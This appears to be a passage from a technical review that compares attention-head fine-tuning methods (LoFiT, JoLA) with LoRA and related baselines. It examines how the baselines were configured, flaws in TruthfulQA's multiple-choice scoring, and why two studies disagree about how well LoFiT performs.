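The strong results for probe-selected heads in the table also need careful interpretation. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, found that probes stop being informative when the examples are too easy to tell apart. For simple instructions such as writing in lowercase, probes on between 643 and 745 heads classified every validation example correctly, so the order in which the method broke ties decided which 48 heads it used. On one of these tasks, ending a response with a fixed phrase, 650 heads had perfect probes, but the intervention succeeded 0.0% of the time. Similar ties might explain why probe-selected heads did worse than random ones on CLUTRR for all three models, but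 Yin and colleagues don't report how many heads tied.

### How strong the LoRA baseline was

The claim that LoFiT matches LoRA depends on how well the LoRA baseline was configured. Every LoRA run in the tables used rank 8 on the query and value matrices. Yin and colleagues say this setup gave the best balance between overfitting and underfitting in preliminary experiments, where they also tried other ranks and corrections to the feed-forward blocks, but they give no scores for the alternatives.

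Later work suggests that LoRA might have done better with different settings. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA does better when it changes all of a model's weight matrices, even with small datasets, and that attention-only LoRA does worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Rank can matter too. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a tenth of the training data and tried LoRA at four ranks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 71.8 at rank 32 to 75.4 at rank 256, a bigger change than any average difference between LoFiT and LoRA. In the same experiment, though, updating 10% of the heads reached 78.8, better than LoRA at any of those ranks. With only a few hundred examples, a higher rank might also overfit, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

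The LoFiT paper tuned LoRA's learning rate on each task's validation set, which many comparisons fail to do well. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and concluded that poorly chosen learning rates had created false gains over plain LoRA. Across LoFiT's seven tasks, the rate chosen for LoRA was 0.001 in 12 of 17 settings and never higher. If the search stopped at 0.001, a higher rate might have done better. LoRA's batch size was 8 except on BoolQ, where memory limits forced it lower. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the choice of batch size can also create apparent advantages over plain LoRA. Both 2026 papers study LoRA variants, but the same problem can affect any comparison that uses LoRA as its baseline.

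The study didn't include full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether LoFiT performs as well. Hardware may have been the reason, since the experiments ran on single GPUs with 48 GB of memory, and full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B at the 32-bit precision they used would need over 100 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but they used a better LoRA configuration than the study's rank 8 on two matrices.

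The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B from early 2024, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Newer models score higher on some of these tasks before any tuning. *REAL* reports an untuned MC1 of 40.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 26.9 for Llama 2-7B, but no LoFiT score for the Qwen model.

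## What truthfulness tuning does to other abilities

All the scores so far measure models on the task they were trained on. Yin and colleagues also took models tuned on TruthfulQA and tested them on other benchmarks. LoFiT had the best average, slightly above the untuned model, and they conclude that it preserves existing abilities better than the other fine-tuning methods. The result comes from only one model and one training task, and some of the differences are too small to trust.

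### The out-of-domain test

Yin and colleagues tuned Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA with each method, then tested the resulting models on three benchmarks with no examples in the prompt. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (real Google search queries), and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

TriviaQA and Natural Questions normally require a written answer. Li and colleagues turned them into two-way choices by asking GPT-4 for a plausible but false answer to each question, and Yin and colleagues reused that version. The model gets a question right if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Guessing would score 50% on these two benchmarks and 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question.

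| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | Average of these three | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 | 60.0 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| LoFiT | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 | 60.5 | 54.5 | 74.9 |
| LoRA | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 58.8 | 51.3 | 73.3 |
| RED | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 73.1 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 | 56.9 | 40.0 | 59.1 |

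Yin and colleagues' claim that LoFiT preserves the model's abilities better than the other fine-tuning methods "across all settings" is not quite right, because LoRA scores higher on MMLU, at 41.0 against LoFiT's 40.5. If "preserve" instead means staying close to the untuned score, LoFiT stays closest of the three fine-tuning methods on MMLU but moves furthest on Natural Questions, where the score changed by 1.5 points with LoFiT, 0.9 with LoRA and 0.4 with RED.

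A half-point difference on MMLU means little, because a single score on its roughly 14,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. For the 3,610 queries in Natural Questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points. Comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. RED's loss of 4.9 points on MMLU and LoRA's loss of 3.0 on TriviaQA are harder to attribute to the choice of questions. But the paper gives no spread between training runs for this test, and that spread could be larger than the sampling error.

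LoRA's shortfall against LoFiT comes entirely from the two-way tests, which, like TruthfulQA, require the model to prefer a true answer to a plausible false one. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish generalization, which means carrying what was learned into new settings, from specificity, which means leaving unrelated behaviour alone. LoFiT's gain on Natural Questions looks more like generalization, and its unchanged MMLU score looks more like specificity. The three-task average combines the two. Neither LoFiT nor LoRA visibly lowered the MMLU score.

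### Inference-Time Intervention as a baseline

Inference-Time Intervention has the lowest average in the table, and it lowered all three outside scores. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model without chat training, where their method raised Natural Questions from 46.6 to 51.3, TriviaQA from 89.6 to 91.1 and MMLU from 35.7 to 40.2. They suggested that MMLU improved because its questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's in form.

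The same method gained 3.6 points on average in one study and lost about 3 in the other, which used a different model and setup. The gap between LoFiT and LoRA is only 1.7 points, so their order might also change on another model.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. It shifts the output of each selected head by a fixed multiple of that output's natural variation, and the user chooses this multiple, called the strength. *REAL* varied the strength on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 48 heads. MC1 was 35.2 at a strength of 10, but 26.1 at 20 and 21.9 at 30, below the untuned model's 28.5. Shifting all 1,024 heads reduced MC1 to 17.8. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intervention cut MC1 from 40.2 to 24.5. Yin and colleagues chose a strength of 15 using validation data, so their baseline is reasonable, but a trained method should beat it easily.

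Li and colleagues' original comparison does include full fine-tuning. All methods in it used 5% of TruthfulQA, about 40 questions, to make LLaMA-7B more truthful:

| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 0.01 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 0.40 |
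| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | not given |
| Examples plus intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | not given |

The first two columns show scores for written answers. The last column shows how much the tuned model's next-word predictions on ordinary web text differ from the original model's, so a lower number means fewer side effects.

Full fine-tuning could change every weight, yet it moved those predictions far less than the intervention did, because Li and colleagues alternated between TruthfulQA questions and ordinary web text during training. They report that the drift rose drastically without the web text. Yin and colleagues describe no such mixing for LoRA or RED, so a different training recipe might avoid some of the damage they measured without making the edit smaller.

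Simply putting worked examples in the prompt beat both full fine-tuning and the intervention.

### Fewer parameters or better-placed ones

Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT does well on outside tasks because it trains so few parameters. Another possible reason is that offsets on the selected heads affect truthfulness and little else.

The number of trained parameters can't fully explain these differences. RED trains far fewer parameters than LoRA but has a lower average on outside tasks. Inference-Time Intervention trains none and has the lowest average. It also makes the same kind of edit as LoFiT, so a small, constant edit can still have side effects. The direction and length of the vectors, the choice of heads, or both must matter.

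Training offsets on the same number of randomly chosen heads and repeating the TriviaQA and MMLU tests would separate the two explanations. If random heads preserved those scores equally well, good placement would not be the reason. A larger edit confined to LoFiT's own heads would also show whether extra parameters in the same place do harm. Yin and colleagues trained random heads but report only in-domain scores for them.

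Such a comparison would have to match the methods on how much they learned, because tuning random heads improved TruthfulQA less, and a model that has changed less has probably also lost less. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way of doing this. It uses a steering vector to compute small weight edits to individual heads and neurons, without training, and compares methods at equal performance on other tasks. Measured that way, its edits beat the best steering baseline on truthfulness by 9.8%. It also reports that LoRA and supervised fine-tuning give a worse trade-off between the target behaviour and general ability.

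*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* comes closest to the missing control. It trained edits on 16 heads of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and compared heads chosen by probes with random ones, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers as LoFiT does. For written answers, random heads often did as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to a rank-1 LoRA on the output matrices of every layer. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five did as well on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

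This counts against the idea that truthfulness depends on a few special heads. But these edits are more flexible than LoFiT's, because their strength varies with the input. The study also used only TruthfulQA, so editing random heads might still do more damage on other tasks. On multiple choice, the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage, consistent with what Yin and colleagues found for LoFiT's heads on MC1.

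Later work has not filled the gap. *LinEAS* (2025) learns activation edits from TruthfulQA and uses MMLU to check for overfitting. This is the right kind of test, but the paper's truthfulness comparison is with another activation method, Lin-AcT. With 1,024 training samples, both methods raised TruthfulQA accuracy, by up to almost 5 points on MC1 and 7 on MC2. With only 32, Lin-AcT either scored below the untuned model on TruthfulQA or, on the small model Gemma2-2B, failed completely on MMLU.

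*REAL* selected heads on TruthfulQA, reused them on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, and reports better scores there than with LoFiT or Inference-Time Intervention. It does not compare its method with LoRA. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

### What the multiple-choice scores measure

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, written to catch falsehoods that models learn by imitating human text. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Lin et al. intended the benchmark mainly for written answers, but most head-tuning comparisons use its multiple-choice version because it is easy to score.

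MC1 and MC2 compare the probabilities of the listed answers only with each other, so they don't measure how likely the model is to write any of them. Suppose a model gives the one true answer a probability of 0.02 and two false answers 0.03 and 0.01. MC1 is 0 and MC2 is 33%. If tuning lowers the false answers to 0.01 and 0.005, MC1 becomes 1 and MC2 rises to 57%. But the true answer is no more likely than before, and 96.5% of the probability now goes to answers that are not on the list, some of which may be false.

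Improving one measure of a model's answers can worsen another. In Li and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning made written answers much more truthful but slightly lowered multiple-choice accuracy. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) tests a method that intervenes on the attention heads of Llama 2-7B-Chat only when it detects a need. As the number of heads and the strength of the intervention increased, MC1, MC2 and truthfulness all rose, but the answers became less informative.

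LoFiT's effect on informativeness is less clear. *REAL* evaluated the same chat model and found 18.7% of its answers informative with LoFiT, compared with 5.3% without tuning. LoFiT therefore made the answers more informative in that evaluation, and the low scores must come from the chat model itself, the way it was prompted or a strict judge, not from LoFiT.

### Surface cues in the answers

A model can also do well on multiple choice by using patterns in the answer choices. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The tree rules out answers that imply one another, since only one answer can be correct, and picks the one that remains. His implementation got about two-thirds right.

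In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a corrected version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form and length. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new version than on the old. If the extra options in the old version had revealed the answer, capable models should have scored higher on that version. Evans, Chua and Lin concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended using the new version from then on.

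Turner's trick doesn't apply directly to LoFiT's scores, because it requires seeing all the options together and the original MC1 scores each answer separately. A cue inside a single answer is a bigger problem, because a model can learn it in training and use it when scoring one answer at a time. The reassurance from Evans and colleagues concerns models in general use, but LoFiT, LoRA and RED all trained on TruthfulQA's own answers.

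The corrected version still contains such cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on the answer choices from half of the benchmark, hiding the questions, and tested it on the other half. It picked the true answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The setup resembles LoFiT's, which also trains on about half of the questions.

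Shortcuts explain only part of that 83%. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes using shallow cues from inferring the question from the options and then answering it properly. Inferring the question is easy on TruthfulQA because many answers restate it. For example, the answer "The red liquid from a cooked steak is myoglobin" largely reveals the question.

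Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled out this kind of knowledge by using only six features of each answer, such as length, hedging and number of negations. A simple classifier with these features sorted answers into true and false with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, since the right reply to a question about a misconception is often "no".

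A head offset adds the same vector whatever the question, so it is well suited to learning a general tendency to qualify or deny. When Yin and colleagues mapped some of the TruthfulQA offsets to vocabulary words, they found "actual", "except", "rarely" and "particularly". Such a tendency would make many true answers more likely without requiring any knowledge of the subject. LoRA may learn it too. The LoRA-tuned Llama 2-13B replied "There are no such species" when asked to name the largest living animal that eats only plants.

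LoFiT raised the chat model's MC1 score by 20.8 points, but its scores on two outside tests rose much less, by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA. These small gains might suggest that tuning didn't teach the model a general preference for true answers, but a model may also miss trivia questions because it doesn't know the answers, and an offset of this size is unlikely to add thousands of missing facts.

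LoFiT changed more than the model's style of answering. When asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, the untuned Llama 2-7B named George Lucas, while the LoFiT version correctly named Richard Marquand, which a habit of hedging would not explain. This is one of a few examples chosen for the paper, but GPT-4 also judged LoFiT's written answers far more truthful overall.

Retesting the tuned models on answers without these cues would show how much of the gain depends on them. Namjoo and colleagues have released a suitable set, TruthfulQA-476. Starting from the 790 pairs in the corrected version, they repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the six cues and refitted the classifier, until it could barely tell true answers from false ones. They then put back any pairs that didn't make the cues predictive again. Yin and colleagues' scores predate both corrected versions, and *REAL* also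 used the original MC1 and MC2.

The cleaned set might still leak answers in ways the six features miss. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag that other researchers had cleaned for a similar reason. A model fine-tuned on the answer choices alone reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

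## JoLA's retest, in which LoFiT falls well below LoRA

The comparisons between LoFiT and LoRA discussed so far all come from the group that designed LoFiT. In 2025 Lai and colleagues reran LoFiT as a baseline for JoLA, their own head-editing method, on newer models and more tasks. LoFiT scored well below LoRA and in several cases below the untuned model, while JoLA beat both LoFiT and LoRA. Both groups conclude that a tiny edit to attention heads can replace LoRA, but they disagree about whether LoFiT can. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how Lai and colleagues configured their baselines.

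### How JoLA selects heads while it trains

LoFiT trains scalings to select heads, then discards them and trains offsets. Lai and colleagues object that the heads most worth scaling may not be the ones most worth offsetting. They also dislike that the user has to fix the number of heads in advance, and that the selection can't change once the offsets start training. (The first objection sounds reasonable, but Yin and colleagues got worse results when they selected heads by the size of trained offsets.)

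JoLA trains everything together. For a head with output z, the rule is

z′ = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m is a scaling vector and a is an offset vector, each with 128 numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The gates g_m and g_a are single numbers between 0 and 1. If both are 0, the head works as it did before training. If only g_a is above 0, the head gets just an offset, and if only g_m is above 0, it gets just a scaling.

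Most gates should end up at exactly 0, so JoLA needs a penalty on the number of open gates. A count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. JoLA therefore makes each gate random during training and penalizes the probability that it is open. This is called a hard-concrete gate. Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, a paper on speech recognition that reuses JoLA's gates, write out the steps:

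1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute log u − log(1 − u), which is noise centred on zero.
2. Add the gate's one trained number, log α. Divide by a "temperature" of 0.33 and apply the logistic function, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch that value so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With these settings, the probability that a gate is open (nonzero) is σ(log α + 0.79). When log α is 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 31% of draws, exactly 1 in another 31%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. When log α is −3, it is exactly 0 in 90% of draws. The probability changes smoothly with log α, so training can close a gate gradually.

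JoLA minimizes

task loss + λ Σ [P(g_m ≠ 0) + P(g_a ≠ 0)]

where the sum runs over all heads and equals the expected number of open gates. An open gate costs the same whether the vector behind it is long or short. LoFiT's L1 penalty, by contrast, charges for the size of every entry. After training, Lai and colleagues fix each gate at its expected value and drop the edits whose gates are close to 0.

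The gates don't depend on the text, so after training g_a a is one fixed vector and g_m m is one fixed set of multipliers. JoLA's final edit is therefore an ordinary head scaling plus an offset, and it could merge into the weights in the same way. The gates matter only during training, when they determine which edits remain. Their randomness may also limit overfitting, since no edit can depend on the others always being present.

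In a run on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, all gates began open and more and more of them closed over 48 batches. According to the slides for the conference talk on *JoLA* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025), scaling gates closed more often than offset gates. This fits another experiment in the paper, in which offsets alone helped more than scalings alone.

JoLA trains 264,192 parameters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, including two gate parameters per head, or about 0.0033% of the model. That is about 250 times fewer than Lai and colleagues' LoRA, but nearly twice as many as both stages of LoFiT combined with 128 selected heads.

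The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of parameters LoFiT trains, and the slides give a third, 0.0035%. That would be about 280,000 parameters, more than LoFiT trains in its two stages combined.

### The tasks and scores

Lai and colleagues used 26 tasks. Eight are commonsense multiple-choice sets, and 14 are subject areas from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. In the other four, the model writes a sentence from a list of concepts, a restaurant description, a statement of given facts, or a summary of an article. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 training examples per task.

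For the multiple-choice tasks, the model has to write the answer in the expected form. For text generation, the table shows BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text. The table also includes two methods missing from the earlier comparisons with LoRA: BitFit, which trains only bias terms, and Representation Engineering (RePE), which involves no training.

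| Method | Llama: reasoning | Llama: MMLU-Pro | Llama: BLEU | Qwen: reasoning | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| RED | 46.2 | 37.3 | 11.2 | 71.5 | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| BitFit | 63.1 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 28.7 | 13.5 |
| RePE | 63.6 | 35.5 | 8.5 | 69.9 | 29.2 | 12.2 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
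| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

On Llama, LoFiT adds only 2.5 points to the untuned reasoning score, compared with 12.9 for LoRA and 16.9 for JoLA. It slightly beats LoRA on ARC-Easy (78.6 against 77.9) and WinoGrande (56.1 against 54.0), but trails it by 24 points on HellaSwag. On PIQA, which has two options per question, LoFiT lowers the model's score from 76.0 to 54.0, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

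In the Qwen reasoning results, JoLA is the only method that improves on the untuned model. LoRA scores 0.4 points lower than the untuned model, and the others score between 6 and 9.4 points lower. Anyone who saw such losses on a validation set would change the settings or keep the untuned model, so these results don't show what the baselines can do when used sensibly.

In text generation, JoLA leads on average by BLEU and by two other measures of similarity to the reference. Some of this lead may come from learning when to stop. In one printed example, the task was to describe a pub called Zizzi near a place called The Sorrento. The untuned Qwen model and the LoRA version each wrote a long advertisement that didn't end, while JoLA wrote "Zizzi is a pub near The Sorrento." Short answers get higher BLEU scores when the references are short, so stopping raises the score a lot here. Training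 on 200 short descriptions should teach a LoRA when to stop, which suggests that its training went badly in this case.

LoFiT's answer did end, but until then it repeated the untuned model's advertisement almost word for word, so the edit seems to have changed the model very little. Lai and colleagues mark the answer down for leaving out The Sorrento, although it mentions the name in its first sentence.

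### Answer format and model size

Many of the untuned scores are too low to reflect what the models know. The Llama model scores 42.0 on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. When it was given a four-option science question from ARC, it replied with all four options separated by slashes, apparently copying the instruction's format, "Answer format: answer1/answer2/answer3/answer4". Training the model merely to name one option would raise such scores.

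Even after JoLA training, the Llama 3.1 model reaches only 62.2 on BoolQ. Yin and colleagues measured 77.4 for Llama 2-7B, an older and weaker model, without any tuning. The prompts may explain the low score, because the template Lai and colleagues list has slots for the question and the options but not for the passage that normally comes with a BoolQ question.

The problem is clearest in the tests on other model sizes, which the table below shows alongside the 8-billion-parameter model from the main experiment. The last two columns are BLEU scores for restaurant descriptions (E2E) and statements of facts (WebNLG).

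| Llama 3 model | Method | SIQA | WinoGrande | Law | Physics | E2E | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | untuned | 23.3 | 2.5 | 9 | 3 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| | LoRA | 31.9 | 29.1 | 12 | 12 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| | JoLA | 37.8 | 49.3 | 16 | 19 | 26.9 | 27.7 |
| 3B | untuned | 27.3 | 5.1 | 14 | 8 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| | LoRA | 50.1 | 43.3 | 15 | 21 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| | JoLA | 63.1 | 56.7 | 20 | 32 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
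| 8B | untuned | 42.8 | 43.9 | 31 | 24 | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| | LoRA | 63.4 | 54.0 | 36 | 44 | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| | JoLA | 66.2 | 58.3 | 40 | 46 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| 70B | untuned | 51.3 | 29.8 | 37 | 32 | 10.3 | 24.2 |
| | LoRA | 61.8 | 56.5 | 42 | 38 | 35.9 | 42.8 |
| | JoLA | 72.2 | 70.3 | 51 | 45 | 46.2 | 57.1 |

In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank with one of two words, so guessing would score 50%. The untuned 1B model scores 2.45%, which means it almost never gave a usable answer. JoLA raises the score by 47 points to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. The tuned model learned to name one of the two options, but the score gives no evidence that it learned to pick the right one.

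LoRA reaches only 29.1% on the same task. If its usable answers were right about half the time, around 40% of its answers were still unusable. A LoRA with enough parameters to memorize 200 examples should be able to learn to write "option1" or "option2", so the cause is more likely a poor learning rate or too little training.

Some scores also fall as the models get larger. JoLA's BLEU on restaurant descriptions is 26.9 with the 1B model and 34.8 with the 3B, but 15.5 with the 8B. LoRA does slightly worse on SIQA with the 70B model than with the 8B, and six points worse on physics. Lai and colleagues stored the 70B model's weights at 4 bits each, which may have lowered its scores, but that wouldn't explain JoLA's low BLEU with the 8B model.

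JoLA's lead over LoRA doesn't grow steadily with model size in the table, although Lai and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from JoLA's selection. Averaged over these six tasks, the lead is 9.7 points at 1B, 9.4 at 3B, 3.4 at 8B and 10.8 at 70B. It is smallest at 8B, the size used for the main experiment, perhaps because Lai and colleagues chose LoRA's settings on that model and reused them for the others, though they don't say so.

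Lai and colleagues also varied the number of training examples on SIQA and WinoGrande. JoLA stayed ahead of LoRA from 100 to 1,000 examples. Their slides extend the curves to 100,000 examples. JoLA is level with LoRA or slightly ahead at 5,000 to 10,000, and LoRA has a modest lead from 20,000 onward.

### What the gates contribute

Lai and colleagues tested the gates by training JoLA with and without them on six tasks. They give the scores for Llama on a conference poster. The table puts these scores next to those for LoFiT and RED from the main experiment.

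| What training edits | SIQA | WinoGrande | Law | Physics | E2E | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with gates (JoLA) | 66.2 | 58.3 | 40 | 46 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Heads, no gates | 55.9 | 55.3 | 36 | 7 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| *LoFiT, main experiment* | 56.4 | 56.1 | 37 | 7 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| Feed-forward blocks, with gates | 52.5 | 52.4 | 36 | 23 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Feed-forward blocks, no gates | 50.1 | 51.6 | 34 | 20 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
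| *RED, main experiment* | 50.5 | 51.8 | 34 | 21 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Both, with gates | 53.3 | 52.1 | 27 | 16 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Both, no gates | 52.2 | 48.7 | 23 | 13 | 8.2 | 12.4 |

The gates help in every row, and they help most when training edits attention heads. The 39-point gain on physics stands out, but the ungated edit scores only 7% there, below the 10% expected from guessing on questions with ten options.

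Without gates, editing heads scores within a point of the LoFiT baseline, and both BLEU scores agree to two decimal places. Editing feed-forward blocks without gates matches the RED baseline just as closely. Separate training runs of different methods would rarely produce such similar scores.

Lai and colleagues may have reused their LoFiT and RED results as the "no gates" results in the ablation. The ablation would then compare JoLA with LoFiT, which differ in more than their gates. Alternatively, their LoFiT baseline may have been JoLA with the gates removed, which would edit every head. This would fit the unexplained 0.0035% in the slides, because a scaling and an offset on every head come to 0.0033%. However, the paper lists LoFiT runs with 32, 64 and 128 heads, which suggests the first explanation. Under either explanation, the ablation and the poor LoFiT result are a single piece of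 evidence.

When the edits were combined, with gates on both heads and feed-forward blocks, the physics score dropped from 46 to 16. Training could have recovered JoLA's usual result by closing every feed-forward gate, so the gates evidently don't always close on harmful edits.

Two smaller tests favour JoLA's design. Making the scaling and the offset share one gate lowered the score in all 12 comparisons across the two models, by 0.6 to 3 points. JoLA also beat three other ways of selecting heads, all borrowed from research on removing heads from a model. But on Qwen those three scored only 55 to 57 on SIQA, far below the untuned model's 76.6, so beating them doesn't show that JoLA picks especially good heads. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would have been more useful, because random heads did well in Yin and colleagues' tests.

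### Why the two studies disagree about LoFiT

The studies share three tasks, so the choice of tasks can't be the main reason their results differ. On ARC-Challenge, SIQA and BoolQ, Yin and colleagues found LoFiT within half a point of LoRA on Llama 2-7B, using 100 examples. With twice as many examples and a newer Llama, Lai and colleagues found that LoFiT trailed LoRA by 13.0, 7.1 and 12.7 points.

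A more likely reason is the way settings were chosen. Yin and colleagues tuned them for each task on validation data. Lai and colleagues judged this impractical for 26 tasks, so they ran each baseline with five fixed settings and reported the average. If, for example, three settings reached 66% and two failed at 40%, the average would be 55.6%, close to LoFiT's actual 56.2% on reasoning tasks with Llama. A user with a small validation set could have picked one of the settings that reached 66%.

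Some of LoFiT's settings were probably poor. Lai and colleagues combined 32, 64 or 128 heads with a learning rate of 0.0005 or 0.005. The lower rate is a tenth of the lowest one that Yin and colleagues chose for training offsets. The Adam optimizer moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so in the same number of steps an offset moves only about a tenth as far at 0.0005 as at 0.005. Any five of the six combinations include the lower rate two or three times.

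JoLA itself starts at a learning rate of 0.0005, but it begins by training all 1,024 heads, and many small edits can add up. With fewer heads, LoFiT would need higher learning rates, as Yin and colleagues found.

A learning rate that was too low would leave LoFiT close to the untuned model, as in its advertisement for the pub, but it can't explain why LoFiT cut Llama's MMLU-Pro average from 40.0 to 27.8. Some runs must have damaged the model, perhaps by disrupting the answer format so that exact matching rejected the replies. ReFT, another baseline, clearly broke down at least once, when the Qwen model tuned with it answered a mathematics question with a string of punctuation marks.

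LoRA may have been tested on more favorable terms than LoFiT. Lai and colleagues describe five settings for each baseline in their appendix but list none for LoRA, and they write in the main text that LoRA beats the earlier editing methods when its rank is "appropriately tuned". The MMLU-Pro scores also suggest a single LoRA setting. On Llama, LoRA's 14 subject scores are whole numbers whose mean is exactly the published average of 42.07, and the scores for JoLA and the untuned model match their published averages in the same way. For the other five baselines, the mean of the listed scores differs from the published average by 0.02 to 0.12 points, as it would if those scores were rounded averages of several runs. The Qwen scores fit this pattern less closely. If LoRA used one well-chosen setting while LoFiT's score averages good and bad ones, the gap between them is mostly a difference in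 tuning.

JoLA may have had a similar advantage. The appendix lists one learning rate for it, with no alternatives to average over. The usage example in Lai, Fraser and Titov's *JoLA* code package also passes a validation set to the trainer and uses early stopping, which ends training once validation results stop improving. Early stopping would matter with only 200 examples, but Lai and colleagues don't mention whether the baselines used it.

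Averaging results across hyperparameter settings can be justified. Someone with 200 examples can spare few for validation, so a method that works at almost any setting is useful to them. If so, the retest is fair evidence that LoFiT is easy to misconfigure. But the comparison would also need to average JoLA's results over different learning rates and values of its penalty λ.

Lai and colleagues drew the training examples with a single random seed, so every method saw the same 200. That makes the comparison fair for this sample, but another 200 might give a different ranking, and they report no measure of variation. The MMLU-Pro scores are whole numbers, which would fit a test set of 100 questions per subject. If so, the standard error is about five points for each subject score and about 1.3 for a 14-subject average. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain why LoFiT scores 14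 points below LoRA on Llama, but it could explain LoRA's 2-point gain over the untuned model.

### Later reruns

Newer studies have run JoLA or LoFiT again under rather different conditions. Shankar and colleagues compared JoLA with LoRA, full fine-tuning and several other methods on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They used development data to choose each parameter-efficient method's learning rate from 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0005, and gave LoRA a high rank of 128. Their own method, AURA, applies JoLA's edits to the heads that Whisper's text decoder uses to attend to the audio, and adds a second gate that opens or closes at each step depending on how scattered or erratic the head's attention is.

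AURA, an extended version of JoLA, came close to a tuned LoRA's word error rate on speech with imperfect transcripts but did not beat it. AURA trained about 500 times fewer parameters than that LoRA, though a rank-8 LoRA would have only about 31 times as many as AURA. The two speech collections in this comparison contain 240 and 450 hours of recordings, however, and LoRA does better on large training sets in Lai and colleagues' own curves. On audio without any speech, AURA cut the share of clips for which Whisper invented text from 89.2% to 1.9%.

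LoFiT did well when other researchers reimplemented it for *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a paper on adapting frozen models. They trained offsets on 10% of the heads in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. On αNLI, where the model chooses the likelier of two explanations for a pair of observations, LoFiT reached 72.6%, 78.3% and 81.4% with no more than 10,000 final parameters. In a preregistered comparison on the smallest model, it beat the researchers' own method by 1.7 points when both used the same total amount of training data.

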